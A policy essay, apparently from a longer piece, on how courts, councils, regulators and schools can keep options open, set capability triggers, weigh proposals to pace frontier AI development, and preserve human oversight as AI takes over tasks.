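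If diffusion is slow, Narayanan and Kapoor expect everyone to do something like moving to a safe niche. When automation makes a task cheap, people turn to tasks that machines can't yet do. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. This is a little too optimistic about those jobs, since post-editing is already one of them and provides fewer paid hours as machines improve.

If progress is fast, a niche that depends on AI's current weaknesses may not last long enough to repay the cost of moving into it. If Lifland and colleagues' forecasts are right, even moving from one kind of office work to another could fail, because AI might learn both at about the same time. Work protected by law would last longer, and public bodies have more such work than translators do.

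Narayanan points out that people can also lose out by overestimating how many skills AI will replace. Someone who expects it to replace them all may stop learning and try to make money quickly instead. If AI turns out to make skilled people more productive, that person will have wasted some of the best years for learning those skills.

### Keeping cheap options open

An institution that doesn't know how fast AI will improve can pay a little more for a contract that lets it switch systems early. Suppose a council can rent an AI system for £80,000 a year on a five-year contract, or for £100,000 a year on a contract it can end after any year. The five-year contract costs £400,000 even if the council switches early. The yearly contract is cheaper if the council switches within three years, and costs at most £100,000 more if it keeps the system for all five. Fast progress makes an early switch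 more likely, which makes the yearly contract more valuable.

*Radical Optionality* argues for governments to keep their options open on a much larger scale. It assumes that AI may well cause a change as big as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do, and that governments will inevitably have to oversee them. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly could reject the first assumption and still want a regulator with staff who can test a model.

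Options work reasonably well in either case, as long as the institution can use them in time. A power to suspend a faulty system is little use if it requires an 18-month inquiry first. Some options also expire without anyone deciding to end them. A court that stops hiring interpreters, assuming it can always hire them again, may find after five years that the training courses have closed.

### Setting triggers in advance

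A capability trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that commits an institution to act when AI passes a certain test. A court service could decide now that if software makes as few serious errors as sworn interpreters on 200 hours of recorded testimony, the court will begin a supervised pilot within 60 days. Nobody would have to predict when that will happen, and interpreters would know what to watch for. The court would also have settled what counts as good enough before anyone's contract or job depended on the answer.

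General measures of AI ability make imprecise triggers. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 means that a measured time horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. With a doubling time of four months, a trigger set at 40 hours could go off nearly five months too early or too late. That may be precise enough to start a course review but not to decide when to ban something. The error could also grow, since Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A court can avoid some of this trouble by testing AI on the court's own work.

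If diffusion is slow, a trigger based only on ability will often go off long before the software is widely used. A school deciding whether to close a course should probably also wait for a sign of use, such as a fall in the number of employers hiring its graduates. If progress is fast, such signs will arrive too late, and the ability trigger is more useful. Institutions could start cheap preparations when the ability trigger goes off and wait for evidence of use before doing anything expensive.

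Narayanan suggests that governments watch for closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people. He thinks regulating this is more important and practical than limiting computing power. But a government could detect it only with evidence from inside the companies, and METR's experience at Anthropic shows that the public may see little of that evidence.

### Slowing the frontier

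Institutions would also have more time if AI developers slowed down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers were asking more for a way to slow down, which doesn't yet exist, than for an immediate stop.

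In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

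A 90-day wait would give testers time to find dangerous faults, but it is short compared with the delays in the table or the time it takes to retrain. It would take several such waits to give a school or legislature much extra time.

Limits on new AI models would do even less for people whose work AI can already do. If every developer stopped building new models today, publishers could go on adopting current translation systems for years. Levy Yeyati studies a different kind of slowdown, in how fast employers adopt AI, and that kind shortens the queue for retraining. A limit on new models affects the queue only later, by delaying when machines learn the next group of tasks.

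David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies would use regulation for their own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford assessments and audits more easily than small rivals can. But the risks may still be real, and a law could reduce the problem by exempting small developers, as the RAISE Act's revenue threshold does.

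Kapoor and Narayanan had raised more general objections in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They want stronger justification for rules that act on harms before they happen, restrict companies instead of the people who misuse a product, or bypass normal lawmaking. They also doubt that governments can keep dangerous abilities out of circulation. Nuclear controls work partly because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would spend more on making society resilient to misuse, though they accept that testing before release can give defenders useful time.

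Amodei's plan would go through Congress, so it would avoid the last of their three complaints. The point about rivals is more serious, because a wait that binds only American companies would help foreign ones catch up. That is one reason the July letter called for an international effort.

Lifland and colleagues think much stronger measures are urgent. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they don't believe companies are on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. A 90-day wait is far too short if they are right about 2027, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a long pause would delay useful products to prevent a sudden change that would not have happened anyway. A short, repeated wait is a defensible compromise if the testing during it is good enough to change a decision. In their November essay, Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing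 change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

### Using AI to adapt faster

AI might also help institutions keep up. It can tutor a translator in medical terms at any hour, draft a regulation or summarise 4,000 public comments. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start building and testing AI tools for decision-making now, and to remove rules that make these tools needlessly hard for officials to use. They still expect the speed of human thought and institutional schedules to limit good decision-making.

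Suppose a regulator takes 12 months to make a rule, with five for research and drafting, four for public consultation, and three for hearings and a vote. If AI cuts the first part to a week, the rule still takes more than seven months. To go much faster, the regulator would have to shorten the consultation and the hearings. Some of that time is waste, but some of it lets a small charity find out about the rule, read it and object.

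Kapoor and colleagues make a similar distinction for medicine. AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want people to ask which parts of a trial could safely be sped up, instead of treating the delay as either fixed or irrelevant.

A public body can also meet a legal requirement for human decisions while losing most of the human judgment in them. Suppose 20 caseworkers each decide six benefit claims in an eight-hour day, which gives them 80 minutes per claim. The agency then has AI draft the decisions and keeps two caseworkers to sign them. Each now signs 60 a day, in eight minutes each. A person still signs every decision, as the law requires, but has a tenth of the time to notice errors such as a mix-up between two people with the same name. The agency has also lost the 18 caseworkers who could have taken over if the system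 failed.

Narayanan thinks people can stay in control without checking every task if they step in at enough points and understand what they are looking at. The agency could have its two caseworkers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the draft, and compare the results. This takes 80 minutes a claim, so it would use up some of the time AI had saved.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the executive branch to get Congress's approval before it deploys AI in certain high-risk areas. Congress can't foresee every choice involved in building a government AI system, and LawAI thinks it unwise to rely on the executive branch's good faith. If approval took a year, agencies might be stuck with last year's model or tempted to avoid review by calling a new system an update. Congress could reduce this problem by approving a use and its safeguards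 instead of a particular model, with a new vote required if the agency wants to remove a person from the process.
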